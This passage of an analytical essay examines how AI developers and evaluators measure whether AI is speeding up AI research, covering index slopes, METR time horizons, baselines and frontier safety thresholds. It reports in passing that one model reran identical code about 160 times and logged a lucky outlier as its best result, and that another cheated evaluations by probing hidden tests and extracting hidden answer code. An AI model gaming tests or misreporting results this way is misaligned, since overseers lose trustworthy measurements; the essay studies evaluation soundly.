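The other two reasons concern the model's usefulness. First, staff reported about 4x productivity, which Anthropic estimated to mean less than 2x progress. Second, early claims that the model had made major discoveries by itself proved overstated when the company checked them. Anthropic notes that it checked only positive claims, so its sample was not neutral.

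The most significant factor was the judgement of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, that after extensive daily use Mythos Preview did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers, especially the senior ones. Anthropic published examples of the model's failures. When asked to make some code run faster, it ran about 160 extra experiments, most of which repeated identical code to get a lucky measurement, and recorded an outlier as a new best. In another case, a user asked it twice to check a tutorial it had written and still found mistakes.

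Some evidence pointed the other way. Outside testers gave the model an unpublished machine learning problem, and it rediscovered four of the five key insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find and implement the same insights. They found that the model judged its own ideas poorly and drew overconfident conclusions. They also warned that the problem might be unusually easy to automate because its results were quick to check.

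The index therefore served Anthropic's limited purpose of showing that an investigation was necessary. Outsiders can check the arithmetic of the slope ratio but not the interviews that determined the conclusion.

### A jump or a steeper line?

Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the old trend line, which rises 13.6 points a year, so it was about five months ahead of the trend. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, scored only about 1 point above the line.

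Some readers took Opus 4.7 as a sign that the pace had not changed. It is weak evidence because nine days left almost no time for Mythos Preview to affect it, although staff had been using Mythos Preview internally since late February. Opus 4.7 also did not beat the top score, so it did not affect the slope ratio.

But the comparison raises the possibility of a one-off jump. Suppose a company's scores rise by 15 points a year, and one model adds an extra 6 points that all its successors keep, while the yearly gain stays at 15. The slope ratio is 1.8 six months after the breakpoint, 1.4 after a year, and 1.2 after two years. If the pace had doubled, the ratio would stay at 2.

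In June 2026, Claude Mythos 5 was on Anthropic's expected trendline. In September, Anthropic put the speedup at 1.5x or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, and then at about 1.7x in the card for Claude Haiku 5.5. In November, METR estimated a speedup of 1.9x since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5x to 2.8x. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, collects these figures. A single 6-point jump would have left the ratio at about 1.4 after a year, so if METR's estimate is right, models since Mythos Preview have probably also improved faster than the old pace.

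The rise from 1.5x to 1.9x in six weeks does not show that the pace increased that quickly. METR's figure is higher mainly because it includes newer, unreleased models, according to the website Globaia. Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October, the Indian Express reported. Once these internal models are included, one can no longer argue that Mythos Preview was a one-time jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. That argument is still possible with only public models, thezvi writes, and only someone with access to Anthropic's data can include the internal ones.

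METR's own estimate of 1.9x also depends on the analysis. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x with different choices about the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4x when METR adds models from other developers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for the 1.4x. Anthropic's early scores may have been too low, which would overstate its models' improvement and make 1.9x too high. Other developers may also tune their models more closely to benchmarks, so that their scores exaggerate what those models can do, in which case 1.4x could be the misleading figure.

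In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than 2x. A fuller, unpublished version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a speedup of more than two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

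With errors this large, no index can distinguish 1.97 from 2. If a company reports only whether its best estimate is above or below the threshold, readers can't tell whether the result was close. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

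### Too few hard tests

The index is least reliable for the newest models, which are the ones that matter for a threshold. Most benchmarks in Anthropic's version are too easy for Mythos Preview, which widened the uncertainty in the model's score.

ARC-AGI has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21, so under the formula, a model that improves from 145 to 150 on the index should go from 48% to 72% on this test. A model that improves from 160 to 165 should go from about 96% to 98%. Both gain 5 points, but the evidence for the second gain is only two or three more correct answers in every hundred.

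Small faults in a test therefore cause large errors near the top of the score range. If the answer key is wrong for two questions in a hundred, a model that should score 98% scores 96%, and its index score falls by more than 3 points, which is almost three months of progress at the old pace of about 15 points a year. The same faults would lower the index score of a model in the middle of the range by less than half a point.

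Epoch AI limits the problem by excluding models with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%. The longer-term remedy is to add harder benchmarks, but that changes the measure. According to *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, Anthropic used 11 evaluations to estimate Claude Opus 4.8's score at its release, compared with 25 for earlier releases, and the older models' scores shifted too. Such changes can move both the old and new slopes, so ratios from successive system cards are not strictly comparable.

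The choice of hard benchmarks can also bias the result. Anthropic uses the benchmarks it regularly tracks and acknowledges that this is itself a selection. A company probably tracks the skills it is working to improve, so its models may improve faster on those tests than at other work. If this bias were constant, it would affect both slopes and largely cancel out, but it would not cancel if the company had recently begun training harder on the kinds of task it tests.

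Benchmarks also favour tasks with clear answers because those are easy to grade. METR limits its conclusion to "well-specified tasks" for this reason, and Lorica doubts that the speedup carries over fully to more complex real-world work. Research includes many less well-defined tasks, such as choosing which experiment to run.

### A scale without a natural unit

Nobody knows whether the step from 130 to 140 on the index is as much progress as the step from 150 to 160, whereas a kilogram is the same amount of mass at any point on a scale. Epoch AI itself calls an index value, taken alone, an abstract number.

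A new scale changes the ratio between the two slopes only if it stretches some parts of the range more than others. If Epoch AI had put its two anchor models at 0 and 100 instead of 130 and 150, both slopes would be five times as steep, and their ratio would be the same.

The table shows four imaginary models released a year apart. The "squared" scale subtracts 100 from the index, divides by 10 and squares the result, which stretches the top of the range. The "square root" scale subtracts 100 and takes the square root, which compresses it. All three scales rank the models in the same order.

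| | Index | Squared | Square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, year 0 | 130 | 9 | 5.5 |
| Model B, year 1 | 140 | 16 | 6.3 |
| Model C, year 2 | 150 | 25 | 7.1 |
| Model D, year 3 | 170 | 49 | 8.4 |
| Gain a year, A to C | 10 | 8 | 0.8 |
| Gain a year, C to D | 20 | 24 | 1.3 |
| Slope ratio | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.6 |

The same four models give a speedup of 1.6x, 2x or 3x, depending on the scale. The benchmark scores cannot be used to choose between the scales, because each scale has a matching version of the formula that predicts exactly the same scores.

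There are two good arguments for using the ordinary index anyway. First, on a given benchmark, each extra point multiplies the odds of a correct answer by a fixed factor, about 1.23 for ARC-AGI. This makes the scale less arbitrary, though it does not establish that equal changes in the odds are equal amounts of progress.

Second, Anthropic's past scores rose in a nearly straight line on this scale. On the squared scale, even the steady progress from A to B to C looks like acceleration, with gains of 7 and then 9. It makes sense to choose a scale on which normal progress is straight, so that a bend indicates something unusual. But the old trend was based on only eight models, and with so few scores, each of them uncertain, a trend can look straight on more than one scale.

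Anthropic's policy explains doubling with an example about compute, in which progress of 9x a year becomes 81x a year. Doubling the index points gained each year matches that example only if each point always corresponds to the same multiple of compute. A tenfold increase in compute might once have added 10 points but add only 8 for the newest models. In that case, a company that went from 10 to 20 points a year would have doubled its pace on the index but reached 2.5 times its old pace in compute.

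## Can the doubling time of task length serve as the clock?

METR's time horizon measures a model's ability in hours of skilled human work, a unit most people understand more easily than points on an unfamiliar index. The time the horizon takes to double indicates the pace of progress.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, set out the method, which has four steps:

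1. Collect tasks of very different lengths. The original suite had 170, mostly in software and machine learning. One of the shortest, picking the shell script out of four file names, takes a person three seconds. One of the longer ones, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes eight hours.
2. Time skilled people on the tasks. METR collected more than 800 attempts, totalling over 2,500 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. For 21 tasks, researchers estimated the length instead.
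3. Let each model attempt each task about eight times, and record every attempt as a success or a failure.
4. Fit a curve to the model's success rate against task length. The model's time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has this form:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ horizon)^β)

The probability of success is one half when a task is as long as the horizon, and β sets how quickly that probability falls as tasks get longer. For a model with a horizon of ten hours and a β of 0.6, the predicted success rate is 80% on one-hour tasks, 50% on ten-hour tasks and 30% on forty-hour tasks. METR also reports the 80% horizon, which for this model is one hour.

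The formula resembles the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, but it bases a task's difficulty on how long the task takes humans, not on the models' scores. METR can therefore calculate each model's horizon separately, so adding a new model does not change earlier results.

A ten-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person about ten hours. METR says AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The ten-hour figure is for a person with little background knowledge of the project, such as a new hire.

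### From horizons to a doubling time

METR plots the horizons of the best models on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fits a straight line. OpenAI's GPT-2 had a horizon of about two seconds in 2019, and o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes in April 2025. That is a 3,300-fold increase, or nearly 12 doublings in just over six years. The line fitted to all the models gives a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

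Task length puts GPT-2 and o3 on the same scale, which few tests could do. METR also runs the tests itself, mostly on public models, so the result does not depend on a company's secret compute figures or its definition of a model generation.

The doubling time is also more reliable than any single horizon. If METR picked tasks that are unusually hard for AI, every model's horizon would be too short, but the slope of the line would barely change. Similarly, METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers on a few real problems in METR's own code. If task lengths were based on maintainers' times, every horizon would be shorter, but the doubling time would be the same as long as the maintainers' advantage did not depend on task length.

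An error in task times changes the measured pace of progress if it depends on task length. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems for which engineers had estimated how long each fix would take. Horizons doubled about every 70 days on those problems, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. The engineers' estimates were too low, especially for the easiest problems, which made the weaker models' horizons too short and the growth look too fast. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises METR for using contrived tasks and timing a small, biased sample of people. Those faults would distort the measured pace only if they affected short and long tasks differently.

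In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and retested 14 models, which produced three new doubling times.

| Models included | Doubling time | 95% interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | 166–240 | Kwa and colleagues |
| 2019 to late 2025 | 196 days | not given | METR, January 2026 |
| 2023 to late 2025 | 131 days | 107–161 | METR, January 2026 |
| 2024 to late 2025 | 89 days | not given | METR, January 2026 |

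Task length doubles faster in trends that start later. This could be a real acceleration, but the shortest window also contains the fewest models. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in their 2024–2025 trend because it included only seven models.

The doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days with the old suite and 131 with the new one, although both estimates used largely the same models. On the new tasks, the measured horizons of two versions of GPT-4 were 35% and 57% lower, and GPT-5's was 55% higher. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The doubling time for the full series stayed at 196 days, partly because METR reused its old results for the three earliest models.

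Later estimates of the doubling time are close to four months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* gives an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) of 4.2 months since late 2024 for METR's software tasks, based on METR's 80% horizons. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives roughly four months. These estimates are about a third longer than METR's 89 days, but they do not cover exactly the same period, and AISI's uses a different success rate.

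AISI, a government body that tests advanced models, also measures the length of hacking tasks that models can complete. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that its estimate of the doubling time fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the trends behind both estimates, and AISI says it is unclear whether the two models represent a new, faster trend.

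### The March 2026 correction

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The software had penalised steep curves, so every model's fitted success rate fell too gradually as tasks got longer. The strongest models succeed at most of the tasks, and their curves cross 50% near the upper end of the suite. Flattening those curves moved the crossing to longer tasks, which overstated the models' horizons. METR (2026) reports that the correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones.

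This changes the doubling time much less than it changes the horizons. If the newest horizon in a two-year series falls by 20% and the oldest stays the same, a doubling time of 89 days becomes about 93 days. In a six-month series, the same drop makes it about 106 days.

METR went on to test other reasonable choices, mainly on Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest 50% horizon.

| Choice | Opus 4.6's 50% horizon |
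|---|---|
| METR's corrected method | 12 hours |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Adjust for errors in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Leave out tasks that METR has made public | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Leave out public tasks and adjust for errors | 5 hours 20 minutes |

The second row is odd because a better success record gives a shorter horizon. Occasional failures on trivial tasks flatten the curve. Removing those failures makes it steeper, so it reaches 50% at a shorter task length. Excluding the public tasks lowered the horizon almost entirely because of a few machine learning exercises that Opus 4.6 did very well on. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those exercises.

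METR says the effects of most of these choices fall within its very wide confidence intervals. But the choices tend to lower the newest models' horizons more than older models', so some of the recent acceleration could come from METR's method.

### Running out of long tasks

METR's January suite has 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them, and researchers estimated the rest. If the best measured horizon rises from one hour to eight in a year, it has doubled three times, or once every four months. If the tasks rated at eight hours really take four, it has doubled only twice, or once every six months.

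Task lengths could be underestimated or overestimated. Kwa and colleagues count only successful human attempts, which probably makes long tasks look shorter than they are. In the March analysis, METR found that 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length, so the tasks with the longest ratings likely include many overestimates.

The suite also has no task longer than 30 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results in May 2026, it reported a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Above that level, the results could not show a faster pace, because METR could not distinguish a 20-hour horizon from a 60-hour one.

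Cheating was another problem when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR detected more of it than in any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. In some attempts, the model submitted code designed to reveal a task's hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
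|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest and lowest estimates are more than four and a half doublings apart, or about a year and a half of progress if task length doubles every four months. The middle interval extends to almost six years of full-time work.

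METR considered none of these figures robust. It based its conclusion that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is reasonable for judging one model, but if METR has to use the trend to judge new models, it cannot use those judgements to detect a change in the trend.

METR publishes its time-horizon measurements on the page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The last logged update was on 8 May, and this was still the latest on 6 October, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. When METR estimated Anthropic's speedup in November, it used benchmark scores instead of time horizons.

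### A halt at two months

A company could also base its trigger on the length of the horizon instead of how fast it grows. In 2026, some critics of OpenAI's fivefold threshold proposed that the company halt when METR's 50% horizon passes two months, as judged by an independent body. They chose two months because they assumed a good researcher working without AI needs about that long to write a paper that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, would accept. They acknowledged the number was somewhat arbitrary.

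A threshold set at a fixed level needs no baseline and no rule for deciding what caused a speedup. Nobody has to wait through months of faster progress before acting. A company can also forecast when it will reach the threshold. The critics, for example, estimated that a doubling time of about 3.5 months left roughly two years to prepare.

But the forecast depends on how METR scores cheating. METR treats a month as 167 working hours, so two months is 334 hours. At 3.5 months per doubling, GPT-5.6 Sol was about 17 months from the 334-hour line if METR counts cheating as failure, and about eight months away if it discards those attempts. If METR counts cheating as success, the model was at most a month away and may already have crossed. Whoever sets the threshold would also have to specify working hours, because two calendar months contain about 1,460 hours, and using that figure would add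 more than seven months to each forecast.

Measuring a two-month horizon directly would require tasks about two months long. Getting three successful human attempts at each of 20 such tasks would take about 20,000 hours of work, eight times the total for METR's original suite.

It is also unclear what a months-long task would be. In a January note published by METR (2026), one of the original paper's main authors wrote that most months-long human tasks involve collaboration, while all of METR's tasks are self-contained. An AI with a horizon of several months might be able to replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager, or a person working entirely alone. METR has no tasks involving repeated exchanges with a human that could distinguish the two.

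Two months could also be too late. Kwa and colleagues thought AI would probably automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours. But a company cannot work out how much faster its research has become from the horizon alone. According to the January note, it also needs to measure how long people spend writing instructions, waiting for AI and checking its output. Even if the AI needs half as many interventions, each may take longer because the remaining failures are more complicated.

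An independent halt at a fixed task length would still be clearer than OpenAI's current wording, but the body enforcing it would have to rely on extrapolation until METR has much longer tasks. A lower threshold, such as ten hours, would fall within the range METR can measure, but GPT-5.6 Sol passed it even with cheating counted as failure.

### Would the horizon speed up by itself?

The doubling time avoids some of these difficulties, because errors that affect all models equally cancel out. The critics suggested that if OpenAI means METR's horizon doubling five times as fast, it should commit to that definition. The long-run doubling time is 196 days, so the threshold would be one doubling every 39 days. In three months at that pace, a 12-hour horizon would grow to about 60 hours, twice the length of METR's longest task.

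Using the doubling time as a measure of pace also assumes that each doubling represents the same amount of progress, which may be false. An AI that can complete one-hour tasks may need to get much better at planning and recovering from mistakes to complete two-hour tasks, while one that can already handle a month-long project may need little improvement to handle a two-month one. In that case, horizons would double ever faster even if research effort and researchers' productivity stayed constant.

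Kwa and colleagues argue mathematically that the 50% horizon must grow faster than exponentially before developers can build an AI that does everything human experts can, however long the task, with at least a 50% success rate. Such an AI would have an infinite horizon, and a quantity with a fixed doubling time never becomes infinite.

The argument does not establish when the doubling times would start to shrink. Suppose an AI makes fatal mistakes at random, once every ten hours on average. It then has a 50% chance of getting through about seven hours of work. To double that length, researchers have to halve the rate of mistakes, whether they start from seven hours or seven months. If each halving takes the same effort, the doubling time stays constant.

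The case for acceleration is therefore stronger if AI can notice and repair its mistakes, so that they don't accumulate over a long task. There is some evidence that this ability has improved. Kwa and colleagues found that 12 of 31 failed attempts by a version of GPT-4 failed because the model kept repeating something that did not work, compared with 2 of 32 for o1, a later model. But long projects also bring difficulties that short ones do not, such as working with other people and dealing with changing goals.

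Even a small effect could make a threshold misleading. The table assumes a horizon starts at one hour, the first doubling takes six months, and each later doubling takes slightly less time than the one before. AI contributes nothing to research in any row.

| Each doubling is shorter by | Doublings until the pace has at least doubled | Time taken | Horizon by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | never | never | – |
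| 5% | 14 | 62 months | 16,384 hours |
| 10% | 7 | 31 months | 128 hours |
| 15% | 5 | 22 months | 32 hours |

In the last two rows, a company would measure a twofold speedup in less than three years even if the pace of its research did not change. A company with a 2x threshold on the doubling time would need to decide in advance how much shortening to treat as normal.

Past data offer little help with that decision. METR found that an exponential curve fitted horizons up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a definite date. But the best horizons then were about an hour, so the fit is weak evidence about how horizons would grow from one month to two. A shrinking doubling time since then could also have other causes, such as AI speeding up research or developers training models to carry out long tasks.

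The AI Futures Project's forecasting model has a setting for how much harder or easier each successive doubling becomes, which is unknown. According to the January note, changing that setting alone can move the model's date for the first AI that fully automates coding from 2028 to 2050.

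## Which years should count as the normal pace?

If the time horizon of a company's models doubled every 89 days, it would be growing 2.2 times as fast as METR's trend for 2019 to 2025, but at the same rate as METR's trend for 2024 and 2025. The company would therefore cross a 2x threshold only if the baseline were the longer period.

Companies have chosen different years. Anthropic's older thresholds used the average pace between early 2018 and early 2024. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) named 2020–2024, and OpenAI uses 2024 alone. A company could also choose a *rolling baseline*, which always covers the most recent year or few years.

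### Long spans, single years and moving windows

Averaging over several years makes the baseline less sensitive to when models happen to be released. Suppose a company's best score on an index rises 10 points in a year, and 5 of those points come from a model it releases on 20 December. If the release slipped by three weeks, the year's gain would be 5 points, and a 2x threshold based on that year alone would fall from 20 points a year to 10. If the threshold were based on a five-year average of 10 points a year, the same delay at the end of the span would lower it only from 20 to 18. Something similar happened with o3, which OpenAI announced on 20 December 2024 and released the following April.

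The weakness of a long span is that comparable test scores are scarce for its early years. A fixed span also goes out of date. If the pace rose by 10% a year for reasons unrelated to AI doing research, it would pass twice the old average in the eighth year.

Using a single recent year as the baseline avoids most of these problems. Evaluators can score that year's models and today's on the same benchmarks, and researchers can remember how they worked then, which helps when a company asks them what has changed. But one year contains only a few major models, so a late release or a lucky result has a large effect on the measured pace.

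A rolling baseline needs only recent models, and it adjusts if the normal pace changes, which could soon matter. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the recent speedup, attributes AI progress largely to companies buying more and more chips and argues that this growth can last only a few more years. Suppose the pace halves when the chip boom ends, and AI then doubles it by speeding up research. Measured against 2024, the pace would be 1x, so a threshold based on that year would miss the speedup, while a rolling baseline would show 2x. A rolling baseline can also cause a false alarm. If the pace halved for a year because of a chip shortage and recovered when the shortage ended, the baseline would also show 2x, with no help from AI.

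### When the baseline follows the speedup

The most serious problem with a rolling baseline is that progress can accelerate steadily for years without crossing the threshold. In the table, the pace starts at 1 and rises by 50% every year.

| Year | Pace | Against year 0 | Against the previous year | Against the previous three years' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5x | 1.5x | 1.5x |
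| 2 | 2.25 | 2.25x | 1.5x | 1.9x |
| 3 | 3.4 | 3.4x | 1.5x | 2.1x |
| 4 | 5.1 | 5.1x | 1.5x | 2.1x |

The company passes 2x in the second year if its pace is compared with year 0, but it never does if each year is compared with the one before, even when a single year brings five years of progress at the original pace. Comparing with the previous three years works better, though the company then passes 2x a year later than it does against the fixed baseline. This method also fails if the acceleration is slightly slower, because the multiplier never reaches 2 when the pace rises by less than about 45% a year.

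A sudden jump causes a different failure. If the pace triples and stays there, a one-year rolling baseline shows 3x in the first year and 1x in the second. A company that had not finished its analysis by the end of the first year would then measure its pace as normal, even though it was still three times the original pace.

Whether this matters depends on what the threshold is for. If the worry is a loss of time, the pace itself matters, because a safeguard that takes six months to build still takes six months, however long the company has been moving quickly. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists, among other dangers, progress so fast that it challenges the response time of human oversight and governance, which would still be a danger after a year at the same pace.

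Overseers can adapt to faster progress by hiring more testers, automating their checks and learning to work faster. This partly supports rolling baselines, since the pace overseers handled last year is then some guide to what they can handle this year. But oversight may not speed up by 50% every year, and using a rolling baseline means assuming that it has. With a fixed baseline, a company that believed its safety work had caught up would have to raise the threshold openly and say why.

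### When the baseline already includes AI help

A baseline can also be too fast because AI was already helping during the years it covers. Suppose AI made progress 1.3x as fast in the baseline year as it would otherwise have been. Doubling that year's pace then means reaching 2 × 1.3 = 2.6x the pace without AI. If effective compute would have grown 10x a year without AI, it grew about 20x (10 to the power 1.3) in the baseline year, and the threshold would require growth of about 400x (10 to the power 2.6) a year. Doubling the pace without AI would require only 100x. With the same 1.3x speedup in the baseline year, a fivefold threshold like OpenAI's would require 6.5x the pace without AI.

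A company could correct for AI's effect on the baseline year only if it had a reliable estimate of that effect. If AI had already sped up progress by 1.3x that year, a measured speedup of about 1.5x (2 ÷ 1.3) would mean that progress was twice as fast as without AI.

AI probably sped up progress by much less than 1.3x in 2024, since studies still found no clear productivity gain from AI in early 2025. The speedup was probably larger in 2025. Anthropic's employees reported a 50% productivity gain that year, which would make progress 1.1x to 1.2x as fast, depending on whether the exponent on labour is 0.3 or 0.5. Twice the 2025 pace would then be about 2.3x to 2.4x the pace without AI, or somewhat less if the employees overestimated their gains.

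A rolling baseline includes more AI help every year. If AI caused all of the acceleration in the table above, the baseline for year 4 would already include a 3.4x speedup, and to double the previous year's pace, the company would have to reach 6.75x the pace without AI. A fixed baseline that ends before AI began to help much avoids this problem.

### Reasoning models and the year 2024

A fixed baseline also depends on when it ends, because progress sped up during 2024, the year the first reasoning models came out. AI research assistants had little to do with this change. The best score on Epoch AI's index rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year after.

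Anthropic's old baseline ended in early 2024, so it included no reasoning models. OpenAI's baseline year includes the arrival of reasoning models, and its example of a generational improvement is a step between two of them. Google DeepMind's phrase "2020-2024 rates", published in February 2025, could mean the four years up to the start of 2024 or the five years up to its end.

The table applies Epoch AI's two slopes to each choice. It assumes that the slope changed on 1 April 2024 and that the earlier slope also held in 2020 and 2021, for which the index has almost no data. The last column shows the result for an imaginary company that now gains 20 points a year.

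| Baseline | Points a year | Twice that pace | Multiplier at 20 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2020 to start of 2024 | 8 | 16 | 2.5 |
| Start of 2020 to end of 2024 | 9 | 18 | 2.2 |
| 2024 alone | 13 | 27 | 1.5 |
| 12 months from April 2024 | 15 | 30 | 1.3 |

Including 2024 in a long span makes little difference, because the span also contains four slower years. The imaginary company therefore passes the threshold under both readings of Google DeepMind's phrase. The choice between a long span and 2024 alone matters much more, because the company would be well short of doubling the 2024 pace.

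There is a good argument for leaving 2024 out of the baseline. The first reasoning models came out when adding more reinforcement learning still took little compute, so their gains may be hard to repeat. If progress in 2024 was unusually fast, a baseline that relies on it is too fast, and the company would be late to notice a real acceleration.

The argument for including 2024 is that people made that year's advance and may make another. Without 2024, the baseline is 8 points a year and the threshold is 16. Researchers with little help from AI had already reached 15, so almost any further improvement would cross the threshold.

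Requiring that AI caused the speedup would filter out some of these false alarms, but the baseline would still affect the result. The imaginary company's pace rose 1.9x with the change in 2024 (15 ÷ 8) and another 1.3x since then (20 ÷ 15), which together make 2.5x. Even if AI caused all of the later speedup, it made progress only 1.3 times as fast. But an assessor who compared today with 2020–2023 and found AI doing much of the research could easily credit it with the whole 2.5x.

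### How Google DeepMind dropped its numbers

Google DeepMind has worded its threshold in three ways since 2024, and the current wording leaves the years open.

| Version | Date | What AI has to do | Example of the speedup | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | May 2024 | be able to accelerate AI research significantly if widely deployed | 3x in algorithmic progress | none named |
| 2.0 | February 2025 | be able to accelerate AI development, or have done so | 2x in AI progress | 2020–2024 |
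| 3.0 | September 2025 | have accelerated AI development | none | "historical rates" |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | have accelerated AI development | none | "historical rates" |

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* gave "improving the pace of algorithmic progress by 3X" as its example. The 2x in version 2.0 applies to AI progress as a whole, so it is not necessarily a lower bar. If better algorithms and more computing power each account for half of normal progress, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress alone doubles the total (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2), so the two examples may describe about the same speedup. In *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), which announced version 2.0, Google DeepMind explained why it wanted strong security for models that can accelerate AI development, but not why it chose 2x or used 2020–2024 as the baseline.

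*Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) removed both numbers. It defines the threshold as "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates", and *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) keeps that wording. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced Version 3.0 that September in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*. They wrote that the company had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that warrant the strictest governance, but did not mention removing the numbers from this definition.

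Google DeepMind came closest to giving a reason for leaving out the baseline years two months later, when it assessed Gemini 3 Pro. It said it had not tried to model the dangers of automated AI research quantitatively because they were abstract, uncertain and without historical data. It had instead set its thresholds where its research indicated "in a holistic sense" that stronger protections were necessary. That is a fair reason to doubt that danger begins at exactly 2x, but a weaker one for omitting the baseline, because a company can measure past progress without knowing how dangerous a speedup would be.

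Dropping the numbers has some advantages. Assessors can now use the period with the best data, and they don't have to argue about whether a speedup is 1.9x or 2.1x. They could also act earlier, since a company might reasonably call a 1.5x speedup "substantial". The change didn't remove a precise limit, because version 2.0 gave 2x only as an example.

The drawback is that outsiders cannot check the judgement. In the table of Epoch AI's slopes, the multiplier for one company ranges from 1.3x to 2.5x depending on the baseline, and every baseline in the table is a historical rate. Without a stated baseline, Google DeepMind can choose its years after it has seen the results. "Historical" could even mean last year, in which case the baseline would rise as research sped up. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a review of the latest version by a member of the Centre for the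 Governance of AI, says that the company could better justify its thresholds and that the policy still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. Google DeepMind could meet much of this criticism, without going back to a fixed number, by publishing the years and the measure it used for each model assessment.

Version 3.0 also requires the speedup to have already happened, a change that may matter as much as the missing numbers. Under version 2.0, a model reached the threshold if it "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development, but version 3.0 keeps only "has been used."

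When a model reaches the threshold, Google DeepMind recommends stronger security against theft of the model and requires a *safety case*, a reviewed argument that the risk is acceptable, before any external release or high-risk internal use. Its examples of high-risk internal use include automating AI research. Read literally, the policy requires a review before the company uses a model to automate research, but the model reaches the threshold only after the company has used it to speed up research.

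The company's early warnings are supposed to close this gap. It sets an *alert threshold* slightly below each main threshold, and it may use its own record of accelerating research as evidence for both. It concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the threshold, citing scores on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks, that were substantially below the alert threshold. Low scores on such a test are good evidence that a model can't yet do much research, but they don't measure how fast the company is progressing, so the company did not have to choose which historical rates to use.

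### Forecasting six years of progress in two

In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies expert predictions, published a survey on whether AI progress would accelerate sharply (METR, 2025). They surveyed eight people with experience in AI or in forecasting its progress, and ten "superforecasters", who have exceptional records of accurate predictions on general questions. The survey shows how easily one question can include two baselines.

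The formal question was how likely it was that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow at least as much as it had over a fixed baseline, the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. That is three times the average pace of those years. Anthropic estimated that effective compute grew 35x a year over the same span. At that rate, six years of growth is about 1.8 billion-fold, so a company would need about 43,000x a year for two years to match it.

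METR added two details to the usual definition of effective compute. A team would get about three months to adapt the old methods to the extra computing power. A hypothetical panel of experts would then judge whether two models matched by comparing their economic value, because older measures of text prediction miss the gains from reasoning models.

The median expert gave a 20% chance of such a speedup, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. Both groups thought that growth in physical computing power was unlikely to accelerate much, and that improvements made after the main training run were the most likely to accelerate.

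METR also asked how the forecasts would change if AI systems passed certain tests by 2027:

- If AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians would be 20.5% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters.
- If AI beat humans on RE-Bench, whose tasks take about a day, neither group would learn much, because many participants already expected it to happen by 2027.
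- If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts thought a threefold speedup more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more doubtful.

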